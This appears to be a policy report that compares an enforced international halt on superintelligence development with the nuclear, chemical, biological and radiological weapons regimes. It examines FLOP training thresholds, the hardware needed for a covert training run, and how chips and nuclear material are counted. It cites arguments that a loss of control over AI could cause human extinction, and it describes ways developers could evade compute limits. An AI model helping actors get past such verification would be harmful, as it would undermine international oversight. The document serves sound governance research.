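# Stopping Advanced AI Compared with Controlling Nuclear, Chemical, Biological and Radiological Weapons: Monitoring, Coordination and Cost

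## What is being compared

Governments already cooperate to control chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The question is whether stopping advanced AI would take more monitoring and coordination than they give to those weapons, and how much more. In this debate, "stopping" means an enforced international halt to AI development that leads towards superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would bind every state and company. Most of the AI that people use today could keep running, but work on more capable general systems would end.

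People who want a halt are mostly afraid of losing control of the technology. An automated process sets the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how a modern AI system behaves, and researchers cannot yet read those numbers well enough to say why the system made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that developers are not on track to fix this before somebody builds superintelligence, and that the result would plausibly be human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit at the pessimistic end of the field, but their case for a halt doesn't depend on MIRI's level of pessimism, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is far more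 than governments tolerate from industries such as nuclear power. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

Many experts reject the premise or the remedy. Scenarios in which superintelligence arrives quickly usually rely on AI speeding up its own improvement. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the danger seriously, but they cite published arguments against that feedback loop, and sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change much. Experts also disagree about timing. The 2,778 who answered the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, though many forecasters now expect that level within a decade.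 Others would rather have government licensing of developers, a joint international project, heavier investment in defences, or victory in the race for their own country than a halt. Donald Trump is among those who want their country to win ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"). Whether a halt is wise is a separate question from how much effort it would take, and an estimate of that effort is as useful to opponents as to advocates.

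### How frontier AI is made

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. To make one, a developer trains a model on a huge body of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Using the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code, is called inference. The same chips can do both training and inference, and a data centre looks much the same from outside in either case, which makes monitoring harder.

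Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. Scher and colleagues use figures of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from China, and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models near the frontier in 2025. Chips differ in speed, so writers on the subject count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, so a chip twice as powerful counts as two. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

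Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and that the shortest planned construction time for one that draws a gigawatt of power is 12 months.

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed has historically fallen threefold each year. If that held for five years, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹, some 240 times less. Single inventions can also exceed the trend. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold on its own. Finke concludes that a treaty limit on computing power does not pause AI development, because methods and data continue to improve. A halt therefore has to restrict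 chips, which are physical and countable, and also knowledge, which is held in people's heads and in files.

### The weapons regimes

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Five members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) count as nuclear-weapon states and commit to pursuing disarmament, while the rest agree to forgo nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. The five also promise not to help the others acquire them. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, including North Korea, whose withdrawal the UN does not recognise as legitimate. Iran is still a party, though La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that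 the country's Assembly of Experts asked the authorities in November 2026 to study leaving.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with the NPT. It was founded in 1957 and had 178 member states in 2024, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of agreements on technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. The agency's safeguards are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency reports what it finds, and the UN Security Council and individual states decide on any punishment.

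The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Its 193 parties must destroy any chemical weapons they hold and must never develop, stockpile or use them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*, states declare their relevant activities, including those of their chemical industry, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, then carries out inspections.

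The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Its members may not develop, produce, acquire, transfer or stockpile biological and toxin weapons. Its small secretariat, the Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit (2026), counts 189 parties. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The convention has no counterpart to the IAEA or the OPCW and no formal inspection process.

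Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. No single treaty covers the radioactive sources that could be used in them, and hospitals and factories in almost every country use such sources. States commit individually to a legally non-binding IAEA code of conduct on how to license and secure the dangerous ones. The 2005 UN convention on nuclear terrorism, which has more than a hundred parties, requires them to criminalize building or using a radioactive device to cause harm.

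### Non-proliferation and arms control

Nuclear verification generally means the measures by which parties to an agreement judge whether the others comply, but the term covers two quite different activities. Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, distinguish the two for readers from the AI field in their essay *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026).

Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to those who do not have it. To support it, IAEA inspectors examine a country's civilian nuclear programme and try to detect, in good time, whether anyone has diverted enough material for a weapon. Panda and McKeon call this "intra-state" verification. Arms control means agreed limits on what the states that already have a technology may build, keep or test. Rival states check each other's compliance under a protocol they negotiate for the particular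 limit. Some protocols let foreign inspectors deep into military sites, as the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles did. Others rely entirely on remote monitoring, such as the sensor network that detects nuclear tests.

Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI "flow freely between both". This is understandable, because AI resembles both a safeguards problem and an arms-control problem. AI chips are like the uranium and plutonium in a safeguards system in that they are scarce, physical, necessary for the dangerous activity, and in wide civilian use. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, found several frameworks that treat the chip supply chain as earlier governments treated fissile material. Krawec, in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the IAEA's tools one at a time. But the United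 States and China are home to most frontier development, and neither would accept a halt without assurance that the other had halted too, which makes this an arms-control problem as well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws on the arms-control record for guidance.

A halt to advanced AI needs both monitoring between rival powers and monitoring across many countries. A writer can easily confuse the precedents for the two, which makes the proposal look better supported than it is. The IAEA's long record comes mostly from countries that had promised to have no nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about what Washington and Beijing would let each other see. Inspections between two superpowers give little guidance on how to monitor data centres in a hundred countries.

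A halt doesn't fit neatly under either heading. The NPT left five arsenals in place. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) contrasts non-proliferation, which keeps a technology away from rogue actors, with a halt, which would stop anyone from creating it, including superpowers and large companies. The chemical and biological conventions are closer in form to a halt because they put the same prohibition on every member. But what they prohibited was easier to define, because everyone knew what a chemical weapon was. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and no one can say exactly which training run would produce one.

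Some specialists would drop the nuclear comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Critics cited in Hatz's review add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private firms do most of the work, and that experts disagree about the risk. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. These are serious objections to copying the IAEA, but weaker ones to using the weapons regimes as a measure of effort. Hatz replies that a comparison can be informative where it fails, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear method would not work for AI.

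### The main example

The main example of a halt in this report is Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. It includes full treaty text and a commentary on precedents, so readers can compare it with the weapons regimes piece by piece. It is also strict, so a looser halt would probably take less effort.

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims for global membership. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

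The second component controls chips. The coalition would cap the computing used to train a model, find existing AI chips and move them into monitored facilities, track new chips as they leave the factory, and check what the chips are doing. The third component restricts research because, as Finke notes, better algorithms would keep raising capabilities even if hardware were capped. The draft would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring, and states would check on each other through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. The last component deals with outsiders and violators. Members would start with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then move on to sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a superintelligence project if those measures failed.

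Scher and colleagues expect the agreement to sacrifice beneficial AI capabilities, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. In their judgement, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree, so they add a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

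The proposed halt is long, potentially decades, which is hard to reconcile with some of the theory. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers. As the world's stock of computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to catch up with the most advanced systems from before the pause, and the other side has less time to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation lasts only until month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These numbers depend on one set of assumptions and are not a forecast, but they suggest that an AI agreement would have to keep tightening its checks just to remain as effective.

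World War II is the upper bound for this comparison. At its peak, the war cost the United States more than 40% of annual GDP, which MIRI cites as evidence of how much states will spend when they believe their survival is at stake. MIRI expects halting advanced AI to cost far less, and the CBRN regimes also required far less effort than the war.

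## What each regime forbids and where it draws the line

An agreement on a dangerous technology can forbid states to own it, transfer it, or create it. Governments have decades of experience with bans on owning and transferring such technologies. A halt to advanced AI is a ban on creation, which causes most of the difficulty in drafting one.

### Possession, spread and creation

The NPT mainly forbids the spread of nuclear weapons, since it let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. Those five also face lighter inspection, because the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities in them, under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The treaty leaves peaceful nuclear technology open to every party, so a country may run reactors and train nuclear engineers as long as it accepts safeguards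 and builds no bomb.

The chemical and biological weapons conventions bind every member equally and mainly ban possession. They also ban development, but diplomats wrote them to address weapons that armies already had.

Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to. Parties must also help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building it. The NPT has no equivalent because the two regimes can survive different amounts of failure. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, and the NPT still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence, built anywhere, comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, a superintelligence ban that failed four times in half a century would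 be useless.

There are few precedents for banning a thing before it exists. The one offered in support of the draft is the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Admittedly, its wording doesn't stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. An accident is unlikely with lasers, because an engineer who designs a blinding weapon knows what it is. But an AI developer may train a model to write better software and learn only afterwards what else it can do. So the draft also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, on the ground that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. In practice, this means somebody has to decide how close to superintelligence developers may get.

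### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem with industrial chemicals. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in World War I, and industry now makes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 post on the blog The Trench. A list of banned substances would have had to either outlaw chlorine or leave it out, and it would have missed any poison that chemists had yet to invent.

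Their solution was the general purpose criterion, which bans purposes instead of substances. Under Article II of the convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The four permitted purposes are peaceful activities such as industry, farming, medicine and research; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. Because prohibition is the default, the ban automatically covers new chemicals. The same rule applies to precursors, the ingredients used to make toxic chemicals. The OPCW's 2000 fact sheet *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* explains that each component counts as a weapon even when stored separately, so a state can't evade the ban by keeping shells in one depot and their contents in another.

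Intent is hard to prove, so the convention also requires that the types and quantities of chemicals fit the purpose their owner claims. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), describes this as an objective element alongside the test of intent. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent may be doing medical research, but inspectors can conclude that a government with several tonnes is not, without having to prove its intent.

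The convention also has three lists of chemicals, or schedules, which set out what states must declare and where inspectors should look. Schedule 1 contains agents with almost no use except as weapons, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with progressively more commercial use. The schedules aid verification and explicitly do not define what counts as a chemical weapon. Chlorine is on none of them, partly because it is produced in volumes too large for any inspectorate to track, yet a state that releases it to kill people breaks the treaty. Even the convention's mature definition is disputed, and The Trench notes that Russia tends to stress the schedules over the general purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention applies the same kind of purpose test to germs and toxins, but has no schedules.

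A purpose test would do little to support a halt, because a developer with peaceful aims could still cause the feared outcome unintentionally. The draft instead defines superintelligence as a system that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't apply that definition before a system exists, and afterwards would be too late. Scher and colleagues therefore add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the draft's limits on training without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The AI draft relies almost entirely on quantity, whereas the chemical convention relies on both intent and quantity, so a great deal depends on where the training limits are set.

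### Significant quantities

Nuclear safeguards have used a numerical threshold for decades. The IAEA calls it a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Uranium below 20% needs further enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb, so its threshold is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors plan their work so that they would notice if anyone diverted one significant quantity.

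A line of this kind is possible because physics sets a minimum amount of material for a nuclear explosion. The explosion needs a chain reaction, and too small a piece of plutonium or uranium loses neutrons through its surface faster than fission replaces them. The smallest amount that sustains the reaction is the critical mass. Good designers can get by with less material than poor ones, but nobody will ever make a bomb from a gram of plutonium, and new research won't change that.

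A skilled bomb-maker could need less than the significant quantity, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The IAEA also warns against confusing it with a critical mass, since it includes an allowance for material lost in processing. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore calls the agency chronically underfunded, so any change is politically charged. The uranium figures haven't changed since the agency's first glossary in 1980. Even the best-grounded threshold in arms control therefore depends partly on budgets, though the two institutions' plutonium figures differ by only a factor of two.

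### The limits in the draft

Nobody has found an equivalent floor for AI. The draft's limits, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses, are:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance, and inspectors monitor it. Smaller runs are free.
- Nobody may give a model that predates the agreement more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
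- Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if a fast network joins them.

The upper threshold is below the amount of compute developers were already using to train models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took somewhat more. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. All of them could stay in use, because developers have published the weights of many and nobody can recall published weights.

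Arms control has precedents for a cap below the existing level. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a precedent for using size as a stand-in for danger, since it limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons to hinder work on the largest warheads.

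Proposals for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand on where it should begin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only four give a number. The draft's 10²⁴ is the lowest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would forbid runs above 10²⁵. The other two would forbid runs only above 10²⁷, but would require licensing or monitoring above 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, but only as the point above which it presumes systemic risk, which brings extra duties and no ban.

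### From FLOP to chips and days

Whether anyone can enforce these limits depends on how much hardware a violation takes. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, the draft's standard. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40% of that rate, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Sixteen H100s would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, reaching 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years. Finishing a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 90 days would take about 320 chips.

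The table extends the calculation to larger clusters. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard each cluster would be to find. They don't assess 320 chips separately, so that entry is an inference from their figures for the sizes just above and below it.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | Quite difficult |
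| 320 | 22 hours | 9 days | 90 days | Unclear to difficult |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit. Under these assumptions, 16 chips need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. They call the two-year run "somewhat impractical", which is fair, though a patient government might accept the wait.

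The limit on further training is weaker. Sixteen chips reach 10²³ FLOP in six months on the slower assumptions and in about ten weeks on the faster ones. Somebody with $500,000 worth of chips, which the chip cap allows outside monitored sites, could train a published model past that limit within a year.

The claim that a secret project would be easy to detect comes from the bottom row. A frontier run uses 100,000 chips or more, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide because of its footprint and power draw. Over 90 days, such a cluster would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, some 300 times what the draft allows. But a 90-day run can break the limit with only 320 chips, which would have cost about $10 million at 2025 prices. The drafters themselves say detection is uncertain at that scale, so advocates can't claim easy detection for a limit this low.

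A cheat who secretly trained a model with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, using 2025 methods, would probably end up with something no better than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. Getting well past the frontier with those methods would take a far larger cluster, which would be easier to find. Missing a small violation is therefore less serious than missing 8 kg of plutonium, which may already be enough for a bomb. This holds only while methods stay the same, because better algorithms would make dangerous runs possible on clusters that inspectors struggle to find. The draft therefore restricts research as well.

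### Training compute as a measure of danger

Regulators are drawn to limits on FLOP for practical reasons, though nobody thinks FLOP are dangerous in themselves. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists these reasons: developers can count FLOP, outsiders can detect the hardware, governments can deny it to others, and few companies make it. The paper compares the role of computation in AI policy to that of uranium enrichment in nuclear policy. Computation also predicts fairly well how a model will score on its basic training task. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can confidently predict that before training it.

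The comparison with enrichment works well on practical points but poorly on the most important one, how the quantity relates to the harm. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium an explosion takes, and governments have tested the answer. For AI, the evidence comes from models already trained. Those around 10²² FLOP have so far looked innocuous, and Scher and colleagues expect that models below 10²⁴ FLOP would not be dangerous with current algorithms. That is a reasonable inference from experience, but it gives no estimate of where danger begins, which could be slightly above the line or a thousand times higher.

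*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, collects the objections to such thresholds. It cites one critic who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute doesn't reliably bring more risk. It also reports, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, that a developer can get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. The draft deals with the first three at least in part, because its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and it limits further training of old models.

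Inference is the larger gap, and none of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* examines addresses it. A model often gives a better answer when it spends more computation on a question, for example by working through many possible solutions, so developers can use more inference to make up for less training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* reports that inference already uses about four times as much computation as training and predicts that its share will grow. It adds that training a model to use extra inference in this way can take very little additional computation.

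The draft has no FLOP limit on inference either. Its chip cap restricts how much inference anyone can do unmonitored, but existing models may run at monitored sites. Scher and colleagues defend this partly because inspectors can check whether anyone is creating a new model much more easily than whether an existing one is doing something harmful, such as research towards superintelligence. They also thought, in August 2025, that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance such research substantially. If that changed before an agreement took effect, a training threshold would no longer be enough, because the models left in use would themselves be a danger and governments would need more invasive controls on what people do with them.

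### Revising the line, and what caution costs

Defenders of thresholds reply that a limit can start low and change as people learn more. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that new methods would soon make any fixed number obsolete, and want regulators to be able to change it quickly. They cite the AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without full parliamentary approval.

Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, left the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. The veto is probably more acceptable to the two countries, but it also makes a tighter limit easier for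 either of them to block. The IAEA has not changed its uranium figures in more than forty years, which isn't an encouraging precedent for updating limits.

A low threshold also forbids uses that are lawful now. *Thomson* (2026) describes the continued training of frontier models for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under a country's own control. Its larger model took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is far below the European threshold but more than four times the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Splitting the work into separate runs would not have brought it under the limit, because two stages made up 85% of the total and at least one of them must have exceeded 10²³ FLOP by itself. Under the draft, the project could continue only with an exemption.

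The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) defends an even lower cap of about eight H100s, in a section titled *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. It concedes that a limit set too low hampers a few people with interesting projects, but argues that a limit set too high kills everyone, so it isn't worth finding out exactly how large a data centre can safely be. This is persuasive to someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility, but it gives someone who puts the chance near zero no reason to change their mind or accept any loss.

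The technical body could reduce the amount of useful work lost by exempting safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that it considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, though either power could veto an exemption. Officials would have to judge whether a large medical model was really only for medicine. Chemical inspectors face the same kind of question about purpose, and knowing that a model used a lot of computation would not help to answer it.

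## Counting materials and chips

The draft halt limits training by quantity, so enforcing it requires counting chips. The IAEA has counted uranium and plutonium for about six decades, and its method is the obvious model.

### Nuclear material accountancy

A state under safeguards first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Each plant then records and reports what comes in and what goes out. Inspectors compare these records with the material itself by weighing containers, taking readings with radiation detectors and sending samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. They can't re-measure everything on every visit, so they seal the containers they have checked, which lets them tell later whether anyone has opened one, and leave cameras running in the storage halls.

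About once a year, the operator measures all the nuclear material on site and compares the total with the records. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal closing stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. It should have 450 kg left. If the operator finds only 447 kg, the IAEA calls the 3 kg difference "material unaccounted for".

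Missing material is more alarming at some plants than at others. Reactor fuel comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them, and a missing one is a clear anomaly. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium, which moves through pipes and tanks as liquid and powder. Some of it sticks to the equipment and every measurement is slightly off, so material can appear to be missing even when none has been taken.

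Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant is designed to handle roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At a plant of that size, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. A thief could take one significant quantity (8 kg, about enough for a bomb) and shift the balance by only a tenth of its normal error.

Inspectors can be confident of catching a theft only if it is much larger than the error. If the 80 kg is treated as one standard deviation and inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can raise the alarm only when the balance is short by at least 1.65 standard deviations, or about 130 kg. A theft would have to be twice that size, about 260 kg or some 33 significant quantities, for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

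Closing the balance more often lets inspectors detect smaller thefts. A monthly balance covers about 670 kg, so a 1% error is less than 7 kg, and the smallest theft that inspectors would reliably catch falls to about 22 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, and a patient thief can take a little at a time. At plants like this, the IAEA depends heavily on seals, cameras and continuous monitoring because material balances alone are not enough to rule out theft.

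The agency also has goals for how quickly it should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

Accounts that begin decades late are less reliable. When the US Department of Energy published a history of its plutonium in 1996, it could not account for 2.8 tonnes of the roughly 111 tonnes made or acquired since the 1940s. The likely causes are poor early measurements and bookkeeping, and there is no sign of theft. Still, the gap equals 350 significant quantities, and any treaty that needed a full American declaration would have to allow for that uncertainty. A register of AI chips would have the same problem, because companies sold millions of chips before anyone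 considered keeping one.

### Chemicals, pathogens and radioactive sources

Accountancy works for finished chemical weapons but not for the industry that could make more. By 2023, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of agent. A 1% error in measuring the world's annual chlorine production would be 550,000 tonnes, several times all the poison gas that armies used in World War I. For the chemicals on its schedules, the OPCW collects national totals from member states, and the exporting country's figure often disagrees with the importing country's.

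The balance has no meaning for pathogens, because the stock grows. Bacteria that divide every 30 minutes multiply about a millionfold in ten hours. A laboratory can count its vials and notice that one is missing, but it won't notice if somebody takes a drop from one and grows more elsewhere. Vial counts are also unreliable. Officially, only two laboratories in the world hold smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, but in 2014 a government scientist found forgotten smallpox vials from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington.

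Radioactive sources are solid items that an owner can count, like fuel assemblies, but they have far more owners. Under the IAEA's code of conduct, each state should keep a national register of the most dangerous sources, including those in radiotherapy machines and industrial sterilisers. No international body keeps a balance of these sources, but the IAEA has a database of losses, thefts and other unauthorised activities that states report voluntarily. It held more than 4,200 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2023, and about 350 had a confirmed or likely connection to trafficking or malicious use. About half of the thefts happened during transport.

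The worst known loss of a radioactive source happened without anyone intending harm. In 1985, a private clinic in the Brazilian city of Goiânia moved to new premises and left a radiotherapy machine behind without telling the licensing authority. In September 1987, two men broke into the derelict building, took the machine's caesium-137 source and sold it for scrap. A scrap dealer opened it, found a powder that glowed blue, and shared it with family and friends. About two weeks passed before anyone recognised it as radioactive. Four people died, and the authorities screened about 112,000 people and found contamination on 249. The source had contained less than 100 grams of caesium chloride. The authority had licensed it properly, but nobody had checked whether the owner was still there. A chip register would be vulnerable to the same failure whenever a small cloud company went bankrupt.

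### The chip supply chain

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* from If Anyone Builds It. Each machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's AI chips. A country that wanted to replicate the whole supply chain would probably need more than a decade.

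The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the four leading American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the most advanced silicon wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and PCs need them too. It also estimates that by the end of 2025 these four companies were taking 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

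Packaging plants are a good place to start a register of AI chips, because inspectors there would see nearly every new AI chip made outside China and little else. Inspectors counting wafers would spend most of their time on phone chips.

China's own production is harder to count. Its leading chip designer, Huawei, relied on TSMC for processors and on imported memory until the United States tightened its export controls. Samsung shipped about 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, enough for almost 900,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. A chip register would therefore have to start with a count of stockpiled components as well as chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) collects outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 production that range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips, though the lowest, from the US Commerce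 Department, may cover only chips made entirely in China.

### How many chips there are, and who has them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives the best public estimate of the world stock, which is about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Chip companies rarely disclose unit sales, so Epoch AI mostly estimates them from reported revenue and likely prices, though for Amazon's chips it starts from the size of two known data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% ranges for many of the individual estimates, and in most of them the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped.

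That figure is already old. Makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, two thirds of them from Nvidia, going by the shares in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Extrapolating that trend gives about 22 million more H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2026, for a total just above 40 million by the end of September.

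The public count also contains ordinary mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the researchers found they had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category. The error had inflated their ownership total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is enough for some 3,000 forbidden runs at about 320 chips each.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Owners other than the five companies and the Chinese companies therefore had almost a quarter, or nearly 5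 million H100-equivalents.

A register of chip owners wouldn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. OpenAI owned very few of these and rented the rest from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

### Locating old chips and registering new ones

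Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reporting by owners, electricity data, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections. Sales records should account for most chips quickly, because five companies have so many of them and all five publish audited accounts. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that governments could find most high-end chips just by locating large data centres from orbit.

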